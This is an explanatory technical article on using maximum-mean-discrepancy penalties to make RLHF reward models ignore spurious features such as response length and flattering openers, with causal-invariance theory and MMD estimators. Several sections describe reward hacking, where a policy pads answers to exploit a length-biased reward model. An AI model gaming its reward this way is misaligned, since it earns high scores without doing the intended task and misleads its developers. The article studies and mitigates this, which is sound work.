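# Maximum-mean-discrepancy penalties for counterfactually invariant reward models

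## Reward models and the features they should ignore

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that score well. But a reward model can predict people's choices partly from features that should not count, such as the length of a response or an opening line that flatters the user. One remedy is to add a penalty during the reward model's training. The penalty is based on a statistical distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and it grows when, for instance, long and short responses have different distributions of scores.

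### From preference pairs to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the wider procedure, known as RLHF, into three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it further on well-written answers, with the same next-word objective, until it reliably answers instead of just continuing the text. The second step trains the reward model, and the third uses it to improve the language model.

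Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods in the later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Preference data are still in use, though; Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes them among the material for reinforcement learning.

Those data come as pairs. A labeller sees a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, and picks one. The pick is the chosen response, $y_c$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_r$. Nobody assigns either of them a mark, so the reward model needs some rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

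$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training then looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the preference loss:

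$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two responses get the same score. It is 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves it unchanged. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, preference data therefore determine the scores only up to a prompt offset, a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. The offset doesn't affect how responses to a single prompt are ranked, but it matters when a method pools scores from many prompts, as the MMD penalty does.

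*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward model design. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a long vector of internal features, and a single linear layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The design does not distinguish features that reflect quality from surface features, so any feature that helps predict the labels can receive weight.

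### Training the policy

In the third step the language model becomes the policy, the model whose behaviour the rewards shape. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second, the KL term, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model it started from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The most common algorithm for optimizing this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and makes those that score higher than expected more likely, while limiting how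 much a single update can change the policy.

This objective has a known optimum, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two responses start out equally likely and one scores higher by $d$, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one $e^{d/\beta}$ times as often as the other. Developers typically choose a small $\beta$, so even a slight, undeserved advantage in score makes a response much more common.

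### How length gets into the score

Take 100 preference pairs, each with one long response and one short one. Suppose the labellers are perfect: they always pick the better response and pay no attention to length. In 70 of the pairs the better response happens to be the long one, because a fuller answer often has more in it. Now train a crude reward model that can detect only whether a response is long. It gives every long response a score of $w$ and every short one a score of 0, and its average loss is

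$$-0.7 \log \sigma(w) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-w).$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(w) = 0.7$, or $w = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. It falls from 0.69 to 0.61, which is an improvement by the only measure that training uses.

A real reward model can also use the content, but it estimates quality imperfectly. Length is easy to detect, and giving it weight lowers the loss as long as length carries some information about the quality that the model has missed.

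Suppose the policy can write two versions of the same answer, one plain and one padded until it counts as long, and both are equally likely before training. The padded version scores 0.85 more. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy writes it $(7/3)^{10}$ times as often as the plain one, or about 4,800 times. A higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and 0.1 is the highest of the four values that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried in their experiments on length in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, the main work on MMD penalties for reward models. An actual PPO run stops well short of the optimum, but it moves in the same direction. Length was a sign of a fuller answer in the training pairs, but it no longer is in the policy's padded responses, and the reward model cannot detect the change. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gets a high score without doing what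 the score was supposed to measure.

Real labellers are less reliable than the perfect ones in the example. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may unconsciously mistake length for thoroughness, which would put a preference for length in the labels themselves. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, describe a cause closer to the example. Annotators following instructions to prefer informative responses often pick longer ones, because informative responses tend to be long. Either cause can produce the same 70:30 split in the data. More data of the same kind will not help, since 100,000 pairs with that split give the crude model the same weight of 0.85.

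### How large the effect is, and in which direction

Li and colleagues measured the effect by training a reward model with the ordinary preference loss on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, then comparing its scores with response length on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation, was 0.533. Surprisingly, the training data did not favour length on average. Prompt and response together averaged about 623 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the chosen responses and 707 for the rejected ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the preference loss itself tends to make reward models learn simple shortcuts of this kind.

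That conclusion may go too far. A minority of very long rejected responses would raise the rejected average even if the chosen response were longer in most pairs. The reward model also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, so the association could have come from the starting weights. The correlation of 0.533 is not necessarily all bias either, because some of the longer responses on a benchmark may really be better. Li and colleagues' corrected model still showed a correlation of 0.468.

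A cleaner test, in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), holds the content fixed. It gave five reward models three kinds of answer to grade-school mathematics problems: a wrong one, a correct one of about 171 words on average, and the same correct answer rewritten to about 477 words. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at both lengths. All five failed, but in different ways. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, yet often preferred the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models scored correct answers lower when they were verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, and seem to have overcorrected.

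The bias toward longer responses is therefore common but not universal. A popular fix subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token. If a reward model already penalizes wordiness, this fix would make its bias worse.

### The spurious variable

A feature like length is called a spurious variable, written $Z$, when the designer thinks it should not affect the reward. $Z$ may be the number of tokens in a response, whether the response opens with "Yes, you are right," or which demographic group the text mentions. The designer must identify the feature in advance, because each response in the training data needs a value of $Z$. That value can come from counting, detecting or labeling the feature, or at least from measuring a proxy for it.

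The definition depends on what the designer thinks. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave that decision to the analyst in each use. In their example, a model uses a film's genre to predict the star rating of a review, which may be a fault or a sensible use of evidence, depending on what the prediction is for. Wang and colleagues likewise explain in a footnote that the "true" causes their method recovers are true according to the user's beliefs.

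Lamparth and colleagues argue that the data cannot show which features are spurious, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, and a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. For example, the 70:30 split above would look no different if people liked long answers for their own sake.

It can also be hard to judge whether length is spurious, because the answer depends on the request. Three extra paragraphs are padding when someone asks for the capital of Peru, but a short response to a request for a full proof has probably left out steps and deserves its lower score. If a designer declares length spurious for every request, training penalizes the legitimate dependence on length along with the spurious one. For this reason, Fein and colleagues asked only that length make no difference to the score when correctness is the same.

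### The penalty and its origin

Once the designer has named $Z$, the remedy is simple to state. Group the responses by their value of $Z$, look at how the scores spread out within each group, and add to the preference loss a penalty that is zero when the groups have the same distribution of scores and rises as the distributions move apart:

$$\text{total loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \times (\text{difference between the score distributions}).$$

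The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary reward model. The penalty measures difference with the MMD, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. Suppose long responses score either very high or very low while short ones all score in the middle. The averages could match and the correlation with length could be zero, but the distributions would still differ and the penalty would still apply. The penalty also applies in the same way whether the reward model scores long responses lower or higher than short ones.

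In the example of the 100 pairs, a heavy penalty would push the crude model's weight $w$ from 0.85 to 0. With no other feature to use, that model would then give each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The hope behind the method is that a better reward model would use the content instead. The designer ultimately wants counterfactual invariance, meaning that a response's score would not have changed had its $Z$ been different and all else the same. Matching distributions is a weaker condition, but ordinary data are enough to check it.

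Veitch, D'Amour, Steve Yadlowsky and Jacob Eisenstein, then at Google Research and the University of Chicago, devised the approach in 2021 for text classifiers. They started from stress tests that change, for example, "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Because altered versions of whole documents are generally hard to write, they worked out the conditions a classifier that passes such tests must meet on unaltered data, and used the MMD to penalize violations. They found that the correct penalty depends on what causes what in the data.

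Wang and ten co-authors at Meta and the University of Chicago applied the idea to reward models in a January 2025 paper, revised that September. Many earlier fixes dealt only with length, for example by balancing the training data or giving the reward model a separate output to absorb length's effect. Wang and colleagues' penalty can be applied to any $Z$ the designer can name, and they tested it on length, sycophantic phrasing, misleading topic words and demographic bias. The method changes only the reward model's training, and the policy still trains with PPO.

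The method is still a research proposal. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the work of Wang and colleagues only as a 2025 preprint, and the September revision does not mention a journal or conference. In December 2025, Li and colleagues left the method out of their comparison on sycophancy because its code was not public. Wang and colleagues report experiments on Llama-3 8B, one of Meta's smaller open-weight models, but no use in a product.

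## Counterfactual invariance and the independence it implies

The argument for the MMD penalty relies on a definition and a theorem from Veitch and colleagues. The definition states precisely what it means for $Z$ not to affect a prediction. The theorem gives a property that every such prediction must have and that can be checked with ordinary data.

### The definition

Let $X$ be a text and $f(X)$ a model's prediction about it. Write $X(z)$ for the text that would have existed if a variable $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. Statisticians call these texts potential outcomes. Suppose $Z$ is 1 if a reviewer liked a pair of shoes and 0 if not. For a satisfied customer, $X(1)$ is the review she wrote, and $X(0)$ is the review she would have written had she disliked them. Only one of the two exists. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) note in *RATE* that this is the fundamental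 problem of causal inference.

A predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

apart from exceptions of probability zero. For a reward model, $X$ is the prompt together with the response, and $f$ is the score. Wang and colleagues adopt the definition unchanged. If $Z$ is length and a response of 100 tokens scores 2.1, then its 50-token version must also score 2.1.

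Counterfactual invariance comes from research on fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) required that a prediction about a person be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to a different group. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proved that this definition is equivalent to counterfactual invariance.

"All else the same" is ambiguous, because changing $Z$ also changes whatever $Z$ causes. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) give the example of Bob, a Black defendant whose risk of reoffending a court wants to predict. They leave open whether Bob would have grown up in the same neighbourhood and gone to the same school if he were White. Length is ambiguous in a similar way, since the 50-token version of a 100-token response might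 leave out padding or half the content.

Length is also a property of the text, so it is odd to treat it as a cause of the text. Veitch and colleagues had the same problem with negation words such as "not", and they treated the presence of such a word as a proxy for the author's intention to negate something. Length can likewise be a proxy for how long the writer meant the response to be.

### Dividing the text into parts

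Nobody can list every feature of a text that $Z$ influences. Veitch and colleagues avoid the need for a list by dividing $X$ according to its causal relations with $Z$ and with the label $Y$, the true answer that the model tries to predict:

- $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part that $Z$ does not affect.
- $X_Y^{\perp}$ is the part that does not affect the label, though $Z$ may affect it.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the part tied to both.

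In one of their examples, $X$ is a product review, $Y$ is whether readers vote it helpful, and $Z$ is its sentiment. The topic might belong to $X_Z^{\perp}$, if it influences helpfulness and sentiment does not influence it. The choice between "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!" might belong to $X_Y^{\perp}$. A very enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. That extra detail belongs to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label.

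In Veitch and colleagues' film example, $X$ is the review, $Y$ its star rating and $Z$ the genre. The label causes the text, because the reviewer's opinion shapes what she writes. They call this the anti-causal direction, and in this case $X_Y^{\perp}$ is the part of the review that the rating does not influence. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, a mention of him depends on both rating and genre and belongs to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$.

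Veitch and colleagues prove that when $Z$ is discrete, as with genres or length bins, the input has a well-defined part $X_Z^{\perp}$ such that a predictor is invariant exactly when it is a function of $X_Z^{\perp}$ alone. The proof does not show which words or qualities this part contains.

### Confounding, selection and colliders

An ordinary predictor often relies on $X_Y^{\perp}$ even though that part has no causal link to the label. It does so because $X_Y^{\perp}$ carries information about $Z$, which is associated with $Y$ in the data.

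A review's sentiment and its helpfulness votes may be correlated because of confounding, in which an unobserved variable $U$ influences both. People who review books may be more positive than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews may also be more likely to click "helpful". Positive reviews would then get more helpful votes even if sentiment doesn't make a review more useful.

The other is selection, in which $Y$ and $Z$ both influence whether an example enters the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, then genre predicts rating within the dataset, even if the two are unrelated among all films.

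Selection has this effect because inclusion in the dataset is a collider, a variable with two causes. Two unrelated causes become associated when we look only at cases where their common effect has a given value. A horror film in this dataset is probably excellent because it would otherwise have been left out, while a romantic comedy could be included without being excellent.

These ideas give a rule, called d-separation, for reading independence off a causal diagram. The rule covers every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means holding its value fixed. A path with a collider is closed unless we condition on the collider or one of its effects, while a path without a collider is open unless we condition on a variable along it. If every path is closed, the two variables are independent.

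### Three cases

An invariant predictor is a function of $X_Z^{\perp}$ alone, so if $X_Z^{\perp}$ is independent of $Z$, either unconditionally or given $Y$, the prediction is too. This is the whole argument for Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 3.2. In the table, $f(X) \perp Z$ means that knowing $Z$ gives no information about the prediction, and $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ means that this holds among examples with the same label.

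| Causal structure | What every invariant predictor satisfies |
| --- | --- |
| The text causes the label; possible confounding, no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| The label causes the text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The text causes the label; possible selection, no confounding, and a purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

In the helpful votes example with confounding, one path from $X_Z^{\perp}$ to $Z$ is $X_Z^{\perp} \to Y \leftarrow U \to Z$, and another is $X_Z^{\perp} \to Y \leftarrow X_{Y \wedge Z} \leftarrow Z$. Both have a collider at $Y$, so they are closed unless we condition on $Y$, and $X_Z^{\perp}$ is marginally independent of $Z$.

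For example, suppose there are 50 book reviews, all positive, and 50 clothing reviews, all negative, and half of each group is informative. Readers vote every book review helpful, but they vote a clothing review helpful only if it is informative. A score that measures only informativeness is high for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, as the theorem requires. Among the helpful reviews, though, it is high for 25 of the 50 positive ones and all 25 negative ones. A penalty applied within the helpful reviews would therefore punish this score even though it is invariant to sentiment.

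With film ratings, the causal direction is reversed, and the rating $Y$ affects the review. Every path from $X_Z^{\perp}$ to $Z$ goes through the arrow $Y \to X_Z^{\perp}$, so $Y$ is never a collider and conditioning on it blocks them all. Suppose reviewers like 40 of 50 romantic comedies and 20 of 50 horror films. A score that measures only praise is high for 80% of the romantic comedies and 40% of the horror films, although it does not depend on genre. The difference disappears when we compare only favourable reviews. A model could equalize the scores over all reviews only by scoring some of them incorrectly.

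When the text causes the label and the data are subject to selection, the relevant path is $X_Z^{\perp} \to Y \to S \leftarrow Z$, where $S$ is inclusion in the dataset. Every example in the dataset has $S = 1$, so we are already conditioning on the collider, and the path is open. Conditioning on $Y$ closes this path but opens the one through $X_{Y \wedge Z}$. The theorem therefore also assumes that the association is purely spurious, meaning that once we know $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$, the rest of the text carries no further information about the label. It also has to exclude confounding, since conditioning on $Y$ would open the path through $U$. If the data have both confounding and selection, neither independence follows.

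In the fairness literature, $f(X) \perp Z$ is demographic parity and $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ is equalized odds. A predictor generally cannot satisfy both, so the right penalty depends on the causal structure. Wang and colleagues derive $f(X) \perp Z$ for reward models from a causal diagram in which length can also influence the human label directly. They later add a version that applies separately to chosen and rejected responses.

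All three cases assume that $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ have no common cause, which Veitch and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Suppose that knowledgeable writers tend to write responses that are both more accurate and longer. Accuracy then correlates with length, even though length doesn't affect accuracy. A score that measured only accuracy would be invariant to length but would still violate $f(X) \perp Z$. The penalty would therefore push the model toward a score that tracks accuracy less closely.

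### What invariance guarantees when the data change

An invariant predictor gives up information, so it is usually somewhat less accurate on data like its training data. It helps when the association between $Y$ and $Z$ changes. Veitch and colleagues call settings causally compatible if they share a causal diagram and an overall distribution of labels, and differ only in the confounder's distribution or the selection rule. For example, books may be rare in the training data but common in use.

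Take the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data. By their Theorem 4.2, it also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in every causally compatible setting. The result covers squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and it needs one of these conditions:

- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and there may be selection but no confounding.
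- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, there may be confounding but no selection, and the effects add up: $Y = g(X_Z^{\perp}) + \tilde g(U) + \text{noise}$.

Under either loss, the best invariant predictor is the average label given $X_Z^{\perp}$, so the proof only needs to show that this average stays the same across settings. When the label causes the text, Bayes' rule computes the average from how common each label is and how $X_Z^{\perp}$ varies for a given label, and both are the same in all compatible settings. In the additive case, a change in the confounder could only shift every prediction by the same amount, and that amount is zero because the average label is fixed. Without additivity, the result can fail. For example, if readers wanted detail in book reviews and brevity in clothing reviews, a new mix of products would change how the best predictor uses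 $X_Z^{\perp}$.

This guarantee compares invariant predictors only with each other. Theorem 4.4 shows that the best invariant predictor does not, in general, beat all other predictors in the worst compatible setting. For example, let $Y$ and $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the whole text be a single bit, $X = \text{AND}(Y, Z)$, which is 1 only when both are 1. Changing $Z$ can change $X$, so an invariant predictor has to ignore $X$ and always predict the average of $Y$. But whenever $X = 1$, $Y$ is certainly 1, in every setting. A predictor that outputs 1 when $X = 1$ and the average of $Y$ otherwise is never worse than the invariant predictor and almost always better.

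The best invariant predictor also performs best in the worst case across compatible settings if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of $Z$ that occurs with one label also occurs with another. Under these conditions, a predictor that does better by using $Z$ where $Z$ and $Y$ rise together must do worse by using it in some compatible setting where they move in opposite directions.

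The $\text{AND}$ example applies to length because, for instance, the extra steps of a full proof belong to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$. A reward model that is invariant to length and everything length brings with it must ignore these steps even where they help every user.

Theorem 4.2 also does not cover the change that policy training causes. The theorem holds the process that produces the text fixed and varies only the confounding or the selection, but a policy that learns to pad its responses changes that process. Exact invariance would still protect against padding, because by definition a padded response would score the same as the plain one. A reward model that satisfies only the independence condition does not have this protection.

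### Independence without invariance

A reward model could score every response 0 or 1, giving 1 to long responses and 0 to short ones for half of the prompts and doing the reverse for the other half. If long and short responses are equally common in both halves, then 50% of the long responses and 50% of the short ones score 1, so the two score distributions are identical. Yet changing any response's length from long to short, or from short to long, would flip its score, and a policy could learn to pad its answers to one kind of prompt and shorten them for the other.

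Independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. One reason Veitch and colleagues give is that invariance must hold for each text, while independence constrains only distributions. They also note that $f(X) \perp Z$ can hold by coincidence even when $Z$ affects the prediction. This can happen when the diagram omits a common cause of $Z$ and $X$. For example, if hard prompts lead to longer responses and also to lower scores, they could hide a real bonus for length. It can also happen when some values of $Z$ are missing from the training data. Matching the scores of responses up to 1,000 tokens does not show how the model will score a response of 3,000 tokens.

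Fawkes and Evans asked how much invariance the independence guarantees, and found that it guarantees none. Their smallest example has a binary $Z$ that may affect a binary outcome, which we can think of as a score. Each case then follows one of four patterns: the score is always 0, always 1, equal to $Z$, or the opposite of $Z$. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the scores are 0 at each value of $Z$, so that the score is independent of $Z$. Let $\lambda$ be the share of cases that are always 0. The share whose score would survive a change in $Z$ is

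$$P\big(f(X(0)) = f(X(1))\big) = 1 - 2p + 2\lambda.$$

The data determine $p$ but not $\lambda$, which can lie anywhere from $\max(0, 2p-1)$ to $p$. With $p = 0.5$, the share of stable scores can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With $p = 0.9$, at least 80% of the scores must be stable, but only because most scores are 0. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independence conditions puts any bound on this share.

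Two further results apply to discrete causal models. First, among the models that satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from this set would almost surely not be invariant. Second, in almost all discrete causal models, an invariant function can use only variables that $Z$ does not affect, so it must be constant if $Z$ affects every variable.

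These two results seem less worrying for text than the missing bound. "Almost all" refers to a random draw from every mathematically possible model, whereas text edits have a particular structure. For example, deleting "Yes, you are right" from the start of a response leaves the remaining words unchanged. A developer would also be content with scores that barely change, which a result about exact invariance does not rule out. The lack of a bound matters even for approximate invariance, and the reward model that flips with the type of prompt shows that the bad case is easy to construct.

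Fairness researchers have had a similar argument. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed that the individual and distributional conditions are basically equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, answered with a counterexample in which each person has two potential measurements, one for each group they might have belonged to, with correlation $\rho$. A predictor that standardizes the measurement within each group has the same distribution in both groups for any $\rho$. But a person's two predictions agree only if $\rho = 1$, and $\rho$ can't be learned from data because both measurements are never observed for the same person.

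Anthis and Veitch do obtain an equivalence, by assuming that the association is purely spurious and that the causal structure is faithful. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data follows from the causal diagram, and none from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption is often reasonable for data that nobody has tuned. It is harder to accept for a model trained with an independence penalty, because effects that cancel reduce the dependence and so lower the penalty. Silva similarly compares building a predictor to satisfy demographic parity with creating an unfaithful distribution.

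Veitch and colleagues accept the gap as a basic limit of observational data and call the independence "in some sense the closest proxy" for invariance. In their tests on product reviews, models with a smaller value of the appropriate penalty changed their predictions less when sentiment words changed. This doesn't contradict Fawkes and Evans, whose results concern what independence guarantees, not what training tends to produce. Learning to ignore a feature may be easier than learning two effects that cancel. Matched distributions cannot show whether a particular reward model ignores $Z$, so testing this requires changing $Z$ in actual responses and comparing the scores.

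### Generated counterfactual pairs

A developer can write a counterfactual version of a response and train the reward model to score both versions equally. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that this would avoid the gap altogether, but they preferred the proxy because such pairs are often hard to obtain for language and models may not generalize well from them. Wang and colleagues also find pairs hard to obtain when training reward models. They write that it is very hard to create a counterfactual response of length 50 from one of length 100.

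How hard it is to change $Z$ alone depends on what $Z$ is. If it is a flattering opening line, a developer can delete it. For gender, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used fixed rules to turn "The female patient … She" into "The male patient … He". They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should matter to the answer. They then trained the policy, not the reward model, to earn equal expected rewards on the pairs where the difference should not matter. Length is harder to change, because someone has to shorten the response without losing any of its content.

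Language models are now tolerably good at rewriting a response so that only its length or only its content changes. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses from 50,000 preference pairs. Some rewrites kept the meaning and changed the length, for instance by adding filler or cutting repeated sentences. Others kept the length and changed the content. A classifier checked whether the meaning was preserved, and about 940,000 rewrites passed the filters. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its length-only rewrites reversed a reward model's preference, and 47% of the pairs qualified. They then trained reward models on the reversed pairs together with rewrites of equal length and worse content.

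On human comparisons in which the preferred response was clearly shorter, the accuracy of the existing reward model rose from 25% to 49%. The model had largely stopped favouring length, but it had not become good at assessing content, since 49% is no better than guessing and its average on the RewardBench benchmark was close to 50% both before and after. The policy trained on it did improve, with responses about 45% shorter and a length-adjusted win rate that rose from 19% to 37%.

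Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, regard ideal counterfactual texts as intractable and use approximations instead. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy, and then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. Crome does not edit spurious variables such as length. To teach the reward model to ignore them, it attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. On 1,105 benchmark pairs in which the correct response was shorter by at least 20 tokens, accuracy rose from 65% with ordinary training to 83%. Accuracy on the whole benchmark rose less, from 81% to 88%, so the gain on those pairs was not just a general improvement. These figures are for a version that compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one.

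Generated pairs also introduce errors. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, asked to change only the sentiment of a text, nearly always corrected its typos as well. Comparing the original with the rewrite then mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling. They therefore rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites, both of which have clean spelling. This removes the error on average if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else. However, the method estimates an average effect, and the average effect of length is zero for the reward model whose preference for length flips with the type of prompt.

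*DynaCF* (2026) avoids the averaging by measuring sensitivity separately for each pair. It rewrites the chosen response to neutralize surface features such as verbosity and formatting, then measures how much the response's score margin over the rejected response changes and whether the preference reverses. When no valid rewrite is available, the method sets the pair's sensitivity to zero, so it treats a hard-to-rewrite response as if its score did not depend on surface features.

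## Measuring the gap between score distributions

The MMD penalty does not require rewritten responses, but it needs a single number that measures how much two sets of scores differ. That number has to change smoothly with the scores so that training can reduce it. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed the MMD in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* to decide whether two samples, such as tissue measurements from two laboratories, come from the same distribution.

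### A largest difference in means

Suppose every short response scores 1, while half of the long ones score 0 and half score 2. The average is 1 in both groups. But the average of the squared score is 1 for the short responses and 2 for the long ones, so the distributions must differ. The MMD generalizes this trick. It takes a whole class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ and uses the one whose average differs most between the two groups:

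$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[f(y)]\big).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the score distributions of the short and long responses, and "sup" means the largest value the difference can reach or approach.

The MMD depends on the choice of function class $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contained only $f(s) = s$ and $f(s) = -s$, the MMD would be the gap between the two average scores. If it contained every continuous function with values between −1 and 1, the MMD would be zero only for identical distributions, but we could not estimate it from a sample. Unless a short and a long response had exactly the same score, some function in the class would equal 1 at every short response's score and −1 at every long response's score, so the estimate would take its largest possible value however similar the two distributions were.

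Gretton and colleagues use a class between these extremes, which they build from a kernel. A kernel $k(s,t)$ is a measure of how similar two scores are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(s,t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the scores are the same and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ is the distance at which the similarity has dropped to 0.61. If we hold $s$ fixed and plot the kernel against $t$, we get a bell-shaped bump centred on $s$. The class $\mathcal{F}$ consists of the functions we can make by adding and subtracting such bumps, with a limit on their overall size that excludes very tall or very steep ones. (In the technical vocabulary, it is the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)

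With this class there is a formula for the best function, so no search is necessary. Apart from a scaling factor, it is the average bump over $P$ minus the average bump over $Q$. Substituting it into the definition gives the squared MMD:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. In words, it is the average similarity of two short responses' scores, plus the average similarity of two long responses' scores, minus twice the average similarity of a short response's score and a long one's. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

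For some kernels, called characteristic, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, and so is the Laplace kernel, which uses the unsquared distance instead of the squared distance. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic, because its MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance.

This guarantee applies only to the true distributions, not samples from them, and only when the MMD is exactly zero. Training never reaches zero, and how much a given difference between the distributions adds to the MMD depends on the bandwidth.

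### Two estimates from the same scores

Take $m$ short responses with scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and $n$ long ones with scores $t_1, \dots, t_n$. Gretton and colleagues give two ways to estimate the squared MMD. The biased estimate replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs, including the pairing of each score with itself:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_b = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i,t_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,t_j).$$

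The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-pairings:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(t_i,t_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,t_j).$$

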